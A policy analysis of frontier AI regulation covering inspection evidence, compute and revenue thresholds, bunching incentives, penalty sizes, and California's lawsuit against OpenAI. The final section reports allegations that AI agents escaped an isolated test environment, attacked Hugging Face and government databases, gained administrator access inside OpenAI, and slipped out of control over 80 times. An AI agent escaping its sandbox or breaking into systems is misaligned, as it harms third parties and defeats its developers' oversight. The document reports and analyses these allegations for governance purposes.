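California's workplace safety agency has randomly chosen some of the firms it inspects. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces chosen this way with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Because no firm had volunteered, careful firms couldn't have selected themselves into the inspected group.

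Levine (2012) told a committee of Congress that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs. The researchers found no effect on employment, wages, sales or credit ratings. According to Scientific American's *Job Killer?*, they estimated that extending such inspections across the country would save about $6 billion, and Toffel argued that random, mandatory inspections were a better investment than voluntary compliance programmes.

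The study doesn't quite support that last claim, because it didn't include a voluntary programme. Both groups of firms were under the same safety law, so the result shows the value of enforcing a mandate, not of having one. It still provides the strongest evidence of cause and effect among these four studies, and it suggests that many firms weren't fully complying with the law until they were inspected.

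The study's main weakness here is its sample, which Harvard's summary of the study (2012) describes as single-plant firms. An inspector who visits a small workshop may point out hazards that nobody there had noticed. OpenAI and Google have large safety teams, so an inspector would be less likely to teach them something and more useful for finding out whether managers had overruled those teams.

### What did the successful programmes have in common?

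King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), through which American nuclear operators check each other's plants. They cite the political scientist Joseph Rees, who judged INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents, though his case study can't show how safe the plants would have been without it. INPO has twice shown its assessments to the government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". In one case the commission ordered a shutdown.

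| Programme | Who checked the firms? | What could happen to a firm that fell short? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, 1990s | The firms themselves | Expulsion, which the association never used | Members improved no faster than non-members (King and Lenox) |
| INPO | The industry body | A report to a regulator that could shut the plant | Lower accident risk, in Rees's judgement |
| ISO 14001 | Usually an outside auditor, every year | Loss of the certificate | Better compliance with clean-air law (Potoski and Prakash) |
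| White House Accord on Super Intelligence, 2026 | An auditor the company hires | Nothing specified | Too early to tell |

The evidence that outside checks help is fairly good, though it comes partly from comparing programmes that differed in many other ways. The evidence that a regulator in the background helps is stronger, because it also comes from Short and Toffel's comparison of plants within one system. The ISO 14001 findings are consistent with this, since every plant in that sample was already under clean-air law. Potoski and Prakash say they don't claim the standard would work if mandatory rules were weaker.

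Expulsion has the weakest support of the three. Responsible Care could expel members but didn't, and ISO 14001 seems to have had no penalties beyond the annual audit. INPO was strong because it could pass information to someone more powerful. King and Lenox accordingly recommend sanctions from "informed outsiders", who could be regulators, independent certifiers or the press. In his later article, King also lists a way to revise the rules as a programme grows, which matters for AI because the technology changes so quickly.

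### Would the same conditions work for frontier AI?

Outside certification is the easiest condition to copy. An auditor could check whether a developer ran its cyber test on every model, who read the results and whether anyone overrode them. This would catch both deliberate corner-cutting and disorganisation. But an AI auditor under the Illinois law will mostly check a developer against its own framework, whereas a clean-air auditor checks a plant against legal standards. Certification also depends on a well-run system producing a safe result, and nobody yet knows how to ensure that for the most capable models.

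Firms also seek certification because it sets them apart. Potoski and Prakash point out that a certificate does little for its holders once everyone has one. OpenAI and Google have both signed the Accord, so the signature doesn't help a customer choose between them. Customers would learn more from an audit that some companies could publicly fail.

Expelling a member would probably work worse in AI than in chemicals. The Frontier Model Forum had only six members when Wang and colleagues scored it, and it would be much less useful without Google or OpenAI, so the others have a strong reason to keep them in. An expelled developer could also keep training models as before. But members of a small group can watch each other more easily, and each has a large stake in the industry's reputation. INPO was small too, but regulation had reduced competition between its members, whereas AI developers compete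 for the same customers.

The most important condition is a credible regulator, and frontier AI only partly meets it. California can sue a developer that breaks its own framework, but SB 53 doesn't provide for inspections, and Short and Toffel's finding is about surveillance as well as the law. The EU's AI Office comes closer, because signatories of its Code give it their full frameworks and it recently gained powers to enforce the Act. The federal government's approach is nearly the opposite of the one recommended in these studies, as it asks for promises and dates but has no agency that inspects the results. It did at least obtain the promises without explicitly threatening penalties, and in Short and Toffel's study the absence of such a threat made firms more likely to keep them.

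Random inspection would need some adapting because there are too few frontier developers to draw 409 of them from a list. A regulator could instead inspect all of them and choose at random which model, which week's logs or which safety decision to examine. Developers would then have to prepare everything as if it might be examined.

It would be much harder to show that inspections of AI developers worked. To detect a 9% fall in injuries with a simple comparison of two groups, researchers need roughly 1,800 injuries in each group. There will never be that many catastrophes of the size SB 53 is meant to prevent, so AI regulators have to judge developers by things that happen before a disaster, such as break-ins during testing, safeguards that fail, or staff who skip a required evaluation.

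Incidents are hard to count fairly. King and Lenox studied one of the most closely measured industries in the country and still worried that members looked dirtier because they reported more honestly. AI developers have no equivalent of the toxic release database, and they decide for themselves how hard to look for incidents. Ranking them by reported incidents would therefore favour those that searched least. A regulator could avoid this by running the same search on every developer's logs, but it would need access to the logs and enough staff who know what to look for.

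## Which firms do the rules cover, and how do size thresholds change behaviour?

Inspectors can examine only the firms that a law covers, and frontier AI laws cover few firms because their thresholds are high. Many other regulations also have thresholds. For example, the 2021 US vaccination rule applied to employers with at least 100 staff. Some firms cluster just below such thresholds.

### Where the lines are

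The three American laws use the same two thresholds, one for training compute and one for revenue. They define a frontier model as a general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 floating-point operations to train. The lighter duties, such as publishing a short report on each new model, apply to anyone who trains one. The heavier duties, such as writing and following a safety framework, apply only if the developer and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year.

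The wording of these definitions is nearly identical in SB 53, the amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The Illinois text is an engrossed bill, a version from before final passage, but *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, a note by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the same thresholds.

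The EU's threshold is ten times lower. Under Article 51 of the *AI Act*, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, regulators presume that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities". This puts the model in the systemic-risk tier, where the strictest duties apply. The provider can argue that its model doesn't belong there, and the Commission can add a model that falls below the threshold.

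| Law | Computing threshold | Revenue threshold | Firms covered (rough estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 FLOP | More than $500 million, for the heavier duties | 5 to 10 with the heavier duties |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10^26 FLOP | More than $500 million, for the heavier duties | Nearly the same 5 to 10 |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 FLOP | More than $500 million, for the heavier duties | Nearly the same 5 to 10 |
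| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | More than 10^25 FLOP | None | 10 to 20 |
| EU AI Act, all general-purpose models | None in the Act itself | None | More than 30 |

The American count of training compute includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by stopping early and finishing the model in a second stage. A firm also becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to take past the threshold. The revenue figure covers everything the group sells, including the advertising that brings in most of Meta's money. New York exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities.

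### How many firms is that?

No government has published a count, so the estimates in the table are rough. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), a Spanish-language news report on New York's new registration portal, names OpenAI and Anthropic as firms that must register, but gives no total. Google, Meta and xAI train competing models and almost certainly pass both the revenue and compute thresholds. Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and Alibaba easily pass the revenue threshold, but the heavier duties apply to them only if they have trained a model of their own using more than 10^26 FLOP. That gives a range of about five to ten firms.

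An undated explainer, *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, reports that three models exceed the thresholds, from developers such as OpenAI and xAI. It seems to describe an earlier draft of SB 53, because it mentions that the Attorney General could change the definition of a large developer, a power the enacted text does not include. Its count is probably out of date too.

Crowell & Moring report that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 FLOP today, and that analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The number of covered firms should grow more slowly than the number of covered models, because one developer can have several models. Thirty models would belong to 15 firms if each had two, and to six firms if each had five. The revenue threshold will also keep many newcomers out of the more heavily regulated tier.

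The best-known European figure, more than 30 companies, is a minimum for the number of providers of general-purpose models and gives almost no information about the top tier. It comes from the first formal requests for information by the EU's AI Office, sent on 29 August 2026. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), an Arabic-language news report, describes the Commission as reviewing answers from more than 30 companies about safety and security. But Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* separates two sets of requests. The safety requests went to an undisclosed number of developers, including some of the most advanced. The requests to more than 30 companies were about copyright and training data, and went to companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks with the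 AI Office.

The estimate of 10 to 20 for the top tier rests on weaker evidence. Every firm above the American threshold is also above the European one. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 FLOP within months. Some would belong to the same American firms and others to Chinese and European developers.

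Better numbers for the American laws should arrive soon. New York requires large developers to register by 1 January 2027, and both New York and Illinois must publish lists of those that have filed. SB 53 has no register. The lists will leave out frontier developers below the revenue line and any firm that wrongly decides it isn't covered. Such misjudgements made New York City's hiring law hard to assess.

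### A firm that earns $2 billion before the heavier duties begin

Suppose a developer has trained a model using more than 10^26 FLOP and earns $450 million in 2025 and $2 billion in 2026. The revenue test in SB 53, as AGORA reproduces it, uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, so the test in 2026 would use the $450 million.

| Year | Revenue that counts | Status under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
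| 2026 | $450 million, from 2025 | Frontier developer, with the lighter duties only |
| 2027 | $2 billion, from 2026 | Large frontier developer, with the heavier duties as well |

The developer is not required to have a safety framework at any point in 2026, although it earns four times the threshold that year. If its revenue comes in evenly, at about $167 million a month, it passes $500 million at the end of March, nine months before the heavier duties begin. A fast-growing developer could release several models in that time. The rule is reasonable because a firm can't know its revenue for a year until the year is over, but it lets the fastest-growing firms grow the most before the duties apply.

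The same firm also becomes a large developer in New York on 1 January 2027, when that state's law takes effect. Illinois gives developers more time. It requires the framework only from 2028, and a developer that qualifies later gets 90 days before the audit duty begins, so for one that first earned more than $500 million in 2028, the duty would begin on 1 April 2029.

The delay also applies when revenue falls. If the developer's revenue fell to $450 million in 2027, it would leave SB 53's heavier tier in 2028, even if millions of people still used its models. An acquisition could move a developer with no sales into the heavier tier, because the controlling company's revenue counts toward the threshold.

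### Should a law measure the model or the firm?

Researchers disagree about whether an AI law should rely mainly on computing power or revenue to decide which firms it covers. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend computing power because more computation generally produces a more capable model. A developer can also estimate the total before training starts, and outsiders can in principle check the figure against the hardware used.

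The main alternative to a computing-power threshold is to measure what the model can do. A cyber test would come much closer to what legislators are worried about than a count of operations. But a model can't be tested until it exists, so a developer couldn't tell in advance whether the law would apply, and one that wanted to avoid the law would have a reason to test badly. Heim and Koessler accept that computing power is an imperfect proxy for risk. They recommend using it as an initial filter to pick out models for a closer look, then using evaluations to decide which safeguards a model needs.

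The EU's presumption fits this advice fairly well. The American laws fit it less well because crossing the threshold triggers the duties directly, without a closer look by a regulator, and developers do their own evaluations.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment essay, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that rules should cover companies that spend heavily on AI research and development, and should apply to how each company works as a whole. In their view, much of the risk comes from a developer's security, its experiments and its use of unreleased models, which can't be neatly tied to any single model. A spending threshold would also still work if developers changed how they train models.

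The disagreement depends largely on where the danger comes from. The summer's break-ins support Ball and Ramakrishnan's position, because the models were under evaluation at the time and a careful company could have prevented the break-ins regardless of the model's size. If the main worry is a stranger who downloads a model and uses it to make a weapon, the model's abilities matter and the size of the firm that trained it is almost irrelevant.

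Algorithmic progress is the strongest objection to a fixed computing threshold. If better methods halve the computation needed for a given level of ability every year, a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train in 2024 would take 1.25 × 10^25 in 2027. It would be just as dangerous but well below the American threshold. Heim and Koessler discuss "effective compute", which adjusts for such improvements, but a regulator would have to estimate the adjustment and developers would dispute it.

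Larger training budgets cause the opposite problem, because more models pass a fixed threshold, including many far from the frontier. Bertuzzi describes the EU's threshold as out of date because it reflects 2023 technology. Experts and EU governments had asked the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so by April. A fixed threshold can therefore miss efficient models while covering ordinary ones.

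Europe can change its threshold more easily than the American states can, because the Commission can do so by a delegated act, a kind of secondary law that doesn't require reopening the AI Act. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year, with the first recommendations due by 1 January 2027. It must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, and whether outsiders can verify this. The legislature then decides whether to change the number.

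The state laws are a compromise between the two positions, and their revenue threshold will probably matter more over time. If 200 models pass 10^26 FLOP by 2030, the computing threshold will no longer single out frontier models, and the $500 million revenue threshold will mostly determine which firms have to write a safety framework.

However, revenue is a poor substitute for the spending measure that Ball and Ramakrishnan propose. New York's original law came closer to their idea. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), it defined large developers as those that spent more than $5 million on computing for a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total. A laboratory that had spent $1 billion on training and sold almost nothing would have met that test. Under the amended law, it would avoid the heavier duties until its revenue was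 high enough.

### Smaller models, open weights and foreign developers

Capable models that need less computing power are the hardest case for the state laws. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, competed with leading American models, although outside estimates of the computation used to develop it were below even the EU's threshold. Developers can also use distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's answers and needs far less computation. The state definitions don't clearly count the larger model's training toward the small model's total. The original RAISE Act did cover models distilled from a frontier model, but Cooley notes that the amended version dropped this. The same amendment widened the definition by removing a requirement that the model cost more than $100 million to train.

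Even a firm that is clearly covered can have uncovered models. SB 53's framework and public reporting requirements apply to a developer's frontier models. If Google trained a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, it would owe California no report on that model, even if the model was very good at hacking. The EU's threshold would cover the model. So would a rule that covered the whole firm, which is probably the best practical argument for Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach.

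Neither measure covers a small firm whose dangerous model needed little computation. California's legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose a catastrophic risk in future, and that this may require another law.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are easier to cover at first release. SB 53 defines deployment to include making a model available for others to modify or copy, so publishing the weights counts as deployment. In Europe, an open licence can exempt a provider from some paperwork unless its model has systemic risk, according to Arab48.

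SB 53 probably doesn't cover a developer that uses relatively little computing power to modify a model someone else has released, though no court has ruled on the point. Suppose one developer publishes a model that took 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and a second uses another 10^24 FLOP to remove its safeguards. The altered model took more than 10^26 FLOP in total. But SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who "has used, or intends to use" that much computing power, and the second developer used 0.5% as much as the first. A revenue or spending threshold wouldn't help, because removing safeguards costs little.

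A revenue threshold could also miss a developer that gives its model away, because the model may bring in very little revenue. Meta and Alibaba would still exceed the threshold because of their other businesses, but a start-up might not.

The rules generally cover foreign developers too. Crowell & Moring interpret the state laws as covering any developer whose models are accessible to users in California, New York or Illinois, which includes practically every major developer. New York's act applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating" at least partly in the state, and National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* notes that the location of a firm's headquarters does not by itself determine whether the firm is covered. Europe's first information requests also went to Chinese companies.

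It is harder to establish that a foreign developer has crossed a threshold. Outsiders would need either its training records or the accounts of every company under common control, and a private Chinese start-up may publish neither. New York asks privately held developers to list everyone who owns at least 5%, which should help trace affiliates, but only for developers that register. Computing thresholds have a modest advantage over revenue thresholds in these cases, because analysts can roughly estimate computing power from a model's size and the chips available, but may have no basis for estimating a private company's sales.

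### French firms with 49 employees

Economists have studied size thresholds for decades, mostly in labour and financial regulation. The best-known case is France, where many labour laws start to apply at 50 employees, including requirements to set up a works council and share profits with staff.

Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used data on the whole population of French firms. The number of firms normally falls smoothly as size increases, but in France it rises just below 50 employees and then drops sharply. The researchers built a model in which better managers run larger firms, and estimated the cost of the regulations that apply from 50 employees from the size of this distortion. Some firms that would otherwise have slightly more than 50 employees stay at 49, while firms that would have been far larger accept the rules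 and hire somewhat fewer people. In their model, workers bear most of the cost, and small firms gain because they face less competition for staff.

Part of the cluster may be due to misreporting, because firms count their own employees and can report the wrong number. AI developers also count their own FLOPs, and far fewer people can check those counts.

Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023), in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, found that the 50-employee threshold affects what firms invent. The share of firms that innovate falls sharply just below 50 employees. When demand for their products grows, firms in that range respond with less innovation than others, because growth would take them over the threshold. The effect is confined to incremental improvements. Firms still pursue radical inventions, presumably because a big success is worth the extra regulation.

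The same reasoning gives a rough idea of which AI firms might hold back. Suppose the heavier duties cost a developer $5 million a year and it keeps 20% of any extra revenue as profit. Staying at $500 million is worthwhile only if it gives up less than $5 million in profit, which means less than $25 million in revenue:

5 ÷ 0.20 = 25

A developer that would otherwise have $510 million in revenue saves money by stopping at $500 million, because it gives up only $2 million in profit, which is less than complying would cost. A developer that would otherwise reach $2 billion would give up $300 million in profit. Only developers heading for revenue between $500 million and $525 million have a reason to stop at the threshold, and few stay in that range for long in a market growing this quickly.

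Bunching just below the computing threshold would be much easier. A developer that planned to use 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP would have to cut its training by only 9%, which would probably make the model only slightly worse and would save money. The French result on innovation suggests that developers of modest improvements would be the ones to trim their plans. A company trying to build the world's best model would need several times the threshold and would accept the duties.

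### American companies near $75 million

Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, is a closer match for the Illinois audit. It requires listed companies to assess their internal financial controls and have an outside auditor examine them. Regulators repeatedly postponed the rule for companies with less than $75 million in public float (the market value of shares held by outsiders).

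Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, compared companies just above and just below this limit. Some companies appeared to manage their float to stay under it, which would have made a simple comparison misleading. He therefore sorted companies by their float from before they had much reason to manage it.

Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009), in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, studied how companies stayed small to keep their exemption. Compared with similar companies that had no such incentive, the exempt companies invested less and paid out more cash to shareholders. They also reduced the number of shares held by outsiders, published more bad news and reported lower earnings. Some of these choices harmed the business, and others only changed how it looked.

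Public float is easier to manage than a year's revenue, because regulators measure it on a single day. A developer with revenue close to $500 million could still postpone a few contracts from December to January. Securities regulators later made such manoeuvres less useful by setting the exit threshold below the entry threshold, so a company already covered had to shrink considerably to leave. SB 53 uses the same threshold for entry and exit.

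### Emissions that moved to plants nobody counted

Firms can also avoid a threshold without shrinking, by moving the regulated activity elsewhere. The US Environmental Protection Agency requires industrial plants that emit more than a certain amount of greenhouse gases to report their emissions, and it publishes the figures. *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions* (Yang, Muller and Liang, 2021) compared power plants that had to report with plants that didn't. After the programme began, the reporting plants emitted less carbon dioxide per unit of electricity than the others, and the effect was stronger at plants owned by listed companies. Publication alone seems to have reduced emission rates, which is encouraging for SB 53.

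Companies that owned both reporting and non-reporting plants shifted emissions to the plants that didn't report. Suppose a company has a reporting plant that emits 100 units and a smaller, non-reporting plant that emits 20. If it moves 10 units of emissions to the smaller plant, the published figure falls by 10%, but total emissions stay at 120 units. A study that looked only at the published data would have mistaken this shift for a cut caused by the programme.

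This is probably the most relevant of the three cases for large AI developers, which are too far above the thresholds to bunch just below them. They could shift work to models below 10^26 FLOP, for which they need not publish a report. They could also divide the training between firms. If one firm used 0.9 × 10^26 FLOP and another added 0.2 × 10^26, the finished model would have taken 1.1 × 10^26, but on a literal reading of SB 53 neither firm would be a frontier developer. The law adds affiliates' revenue together but has no matching rule for computation, so even two subsidiaries of one company might try this, though a court could well reject the arrangement.

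Anthropic and OpenAI may already be doing something similar, since they keep their stricter promises out of the frameworks they wrote to comply with the law.

### Has any AI firm bunched?

No study appears to have shown an AI firm holding down its revenue or computation to avoid a safety law, but this is weak evidence that none has, because such behaviour would be very hard to detect. The French researchers could find a cluster because they had data on an entire country's firms. Five to ten covered developers are too few to form a visible cluster, and one developer just below the threshold could be there for many other reasons, such as its budget or the number of chips it owns.

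The necessary data are also mostly private. SB 53 doesn't require developers to publish how much computation they used to train a model, and the EU requires providers to document that figure only for regulators. A developer that stopped training at 0.99 × 10^26 FLOP would have no duty under SB 53 to tell anyone.

If the projection of more than 200 models by 2030 is right, researchers may have enough of them to look for a cluster just below the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP and a gap just above it. They could also use the lower European threshold of 10^25. If developers are avoiding the law, those that sell in Europe should cluster below that threshold, while those that sell only elsewhere should not. For now, it would be more useful for a regulator to ask registered developers which of their models fall just short of the threshold and how they counted the FLOP.

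## How are the rules enforced, and do the penalties matter to a large firm?

The European Commission can fine a company that gives a misleading answer about, for example, how it counted its FLOPs. California's Attorney General has to sue, and the most he can win for one violation of SB 53 is $1 million, which a firm with revenue of $20 billion a year takes in every 26 minutes. Fines of that size hardly matter to the largest developers unless a court counts hundreds of violations. A court order to change how a company tests its models would matter much more, and California asked for one when it sued OpenAI in November 2026.

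### From a skipped test to a penalty

Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework to run a cyber test on every new model, then releases one without it. Under SB 53, the state would have to complete four steps to punish the developer.

1. Someone notices. An employee is the likeliest source, because the developer writes the public report on the model and can describe its testing vaguely. SB 53 forbids retaliation against staff responsible for the most serious risks if they report a violation to the authorities, and the largest developers must run an anonymous internal channel for such reports.
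2. The Attorney General investigates. Only he can sue for penalties under SB 53, so a customer or rival can only complain to him. He can subpoena documents, but if the company holds them back he has to ask a judge to order it to comply.
3. The state proves its case. It has to show what the framework required on the day of the release, and that the developer probably didn't do it. It doesn't have to show that the model hurt anyone.
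4. A judge sets the penalty according to how severe the violation was, up to $1 million, and the developer can appeal.

A violation is harder to prove than it looks, because the developer wrote the rule and can argue about what it means, as OpenAI did over GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reported that the head of the watchdog group that made that complaint thought a violation would be "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". But a low standard is also hard to enforce when it consists of vague promises. The Attorney General's office wouldn't say whether it was investigating, so developers in a similar position can't tell how seriously the state takes such complaints.

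### How large are the penalties?

New York's amended RAISE Act has the same $1 million maximum penalty as SB 53 for a first violation and raises it to $3 million for later ones. The version that New York's legislature first passed would have allowed $10 million and $30 million. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the maximum grows with the firm.

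| Law | Maximum penalty | Firm with revenue of $500 million | Firm with revenue of $20 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 0.2% of revenue | 0.005% |
| New York RAISE Act, later violations | $3 million per violation | 0.6% | 0.015% |
| EU AI Act | 3% of turnover or €15 million | About 3% | 3%, or $600 million |

A flat maximum penalty is hardest on the smallest firm the law covers. Suppose running the cyber test properly would delay a launch by two weeks and cost the developer 5% of its revenue for those two weeks. A firm with annual revenue of $500 million would lose just under $1 million, so SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million would roughly cancel the gain from skipping the test if the firm were certain to be caught. A firm with annual revenue of $20 billion would lose about $38 million, so skipping the test would save it about $37 million even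 if it paid the maximum every time.

The EU's maximum of $600 million would deter the larger firm if it expected to pay it at least 6.4% of the time:

38.5 ÷ 600 ≈ 0.064

Regulators rarely impose the maximum, though. The EU's data protection law allows fines of up to 4% of turnover, but the €1.2 billion fine that Irish regulators imposed on Meta under it in May 2023 was about 1% of the company's revenue for the previous year. With a fine of 1% of turnover, or $200 million, the firm in the example would have to expect to be fined about 19% of the time.

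These sums leave out embarrassment, legal fees and executives' attention, which could easily cost a large company more than $1 million. SB 53's penalty may therefore work mostly by making a breach official. That would still be useful, because customers and journalists could stop arguing about whether the company had broken its word.

### What counts as one violation?

SB 53 sets its maximum penalty "per violation" but doesn't define how to count violations. If the developer with $20 billion in revenue skipped the cyber test on four models and sold each for 90 days, a judge might count one broken promise (a maximum of $1 million), four untested models ($4 million) or every day each model was on sale ($360 million). The last figure is 1.8% of the firm's revenue, in the same range as a European fine.

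A court might well refuse to count each day of a breach as a separate violation, although Fortune mentions duration among the factors that could push the total into the millions. Legislators who want daily penalties usually write them into the law, as Congress did in the Clean Air Act, and California's legislature didn't do so here. Four violations seems the most natural count, since the developer broke its promise once for each model. No court has ruled on the question.

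Under California's consumer protection laws, a small fine per violation can become a very large total if each misleading message counts separately. In 2022 a state appeal court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, a surgical implant. The trial judge had set the penalty at $1,250 per violation, but the court counted roughly 240,000 violations, including individual brochures and other marketing materials. The case against OpenAI rests partly on the same law.

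### California's case against OpenAI

CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that in July 2026 OpenAI was testing two models, one of them unreleased, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. Agents running on the models got out, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software, for about two and a half days. About 700 agents allegedly took part. Hugging Face detected the breach before OpenAI or a regulator did, and OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later.

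Pennsylvania joined a coalition of 15 that demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California Attorney General Rob Bonta had opened an investigation by early September and served a subpoena at the end of that month. The California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a wider inquiry into incidents involving the company's models. On 16 November, Bonta sued OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and its operating company in San Francisco Superior Court.

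In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It alleges that OpenAI removes from its experimental models some of the safeguards it puts on released ones, and that in the weeks before the attack the company ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies while assuring the public that it kept tests under strict control.

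The state describes the Hugging Face attack as one of several. Agents allegedly broke into code databases, public websites and foreign government databases holding health information, and gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. IBTimes UK adds that one alleged incident, in June, involved non-public data on Australian government websites.

According to the state, OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta has called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", which makes the others sound like attacks too. IBTimes UK points out that these are cases the company reported itself, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been harmless.

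#### The two claims

California's first claim is under its Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled people about how safely it developed and tested its models and let agents into other people's systems without permission. Its second claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it unreasonably interferes with a right shared by the whole community. This claim depends on weighing the possible harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users against the social value of unsafe testing.

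The nuisance claim is the less predictable of the two, because lawyers have had mixed results applying an old doctrine to new industries. Three paint makers agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million to settle a California nuisance case over lead paint, but two years later an Orange County judge rejected a similar case against opioid manufacturers. OpenAI's agents had already broken into real systems when the state sued, but much of the danger the state describes hasn't happened, including the damage to power grids and hospitals mentioned in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026).

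#### Penalties and orders

The state is seeking civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant, far less than SB 53's $1 million. The total again depends on what the court counts as a violation.

| What the court might count | Violations | Maximum for the two named defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Each loss of control that OpenAI admitted | 80 | $400,000 |
| Each agent in the Hugging Face attack | 700 | $3.5 million |
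| Each customer who saw a misleading statement, if there were a million | 1,000,000 | $5 billion |

These are illustrations, and a judge must consider how serious the misconduct was and what the defendant can afford before setting the amount. But the range shows why the misleading statements could matter more financially than the attack itself.

Money isn't the state's main goal. *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026) describes the suit as an effort to force OpenAI to change its business practices. The state has asked for injunctions, the return of money OpenAI gained through unfair competition, and disgorgement, which would make the company give up profits from the alleged misconduct. Barmann reported that the state also wants damages, but the complaint's title lists penalties and court orders, and damages normally go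 to victims.

An injunction could hurt OpenAI far more than a fine. If a judge ordered it to stop testing its most capable models until it could show that the test environment was secure, it might lose weeks of development while its rivals carried on. It could also face contempt proceedings if it disobeyed.

#### The subpoenas

Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. The company allegedly refused to give details of "the full universe of incidents known to the company" and answered the subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages to outsiders. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) describes this, on the state's account, as stonewalling. The Los Angeles Times reports that the state sent detailed questions, which the state says OpenAI hasn't answered.

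This allegation concerns a different law, but it matters for SB 53 because the state has few ways to see inside a developer, and a subpoena is the most powerful of them. If a company can reply with blog posts for six weeks and face only a lawsuit that was likely anyway, the duty to follow a safety framework will be very hard to enforce. However, the public has only the state's description of the replies. Large companies often dispute the scope of a subpoena, and some of what OpenAI redacted may have been sensitive information about security flaws.

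#### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, complained that the state seemed to be singling out one company for a problem that all the leading labs have found. He told the Associated Press that since July the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions or goals. He also said the company had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office and would continue to do so, which is hard to reconcile with the state's account.

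He is right that OpenAI wasn't the only developer whose models broke into other companies' systems, but that could help or hurt the company's defence. If every leading developer has the problem, perhaps nobody yet knows how to prevent it, and it would be unfair to punish one company for failing. But a problem the whole industry knew about is easier to call foreseeable, and foreseeability is central to the state's case. Much may depend on when OpenAI knew. Most of the break-ins became public after July, but the state says the company had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.

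No court has ruled on any of this.

### Why the state didn't sue under SB 53

The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and the public nuisance section of the Civil Code, and neither claim is brought under SB 53. SB 53 doesn't appear in the state's opening allegations, or in the accounts of the suit by Associated Press, CBS News and IBTimes UK. A breach of SB 53 could still support the unfair competition claim, because the Unfair Competition Law treats a breach of almost any other law as an unlawful business practice.

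The choice is surprising at first, because OpenAI had adopted a framework under SB 53 in May, and breaking internal safety policies is close to the conduct that the law punishes. The law's definitions probably explain some of it. SB 53 counts a loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the Hugging Face attack doesn't seem to have hurt anyone. The one category that doesn't require harm covers models that deceive their developer in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, which the state would have had to prove.

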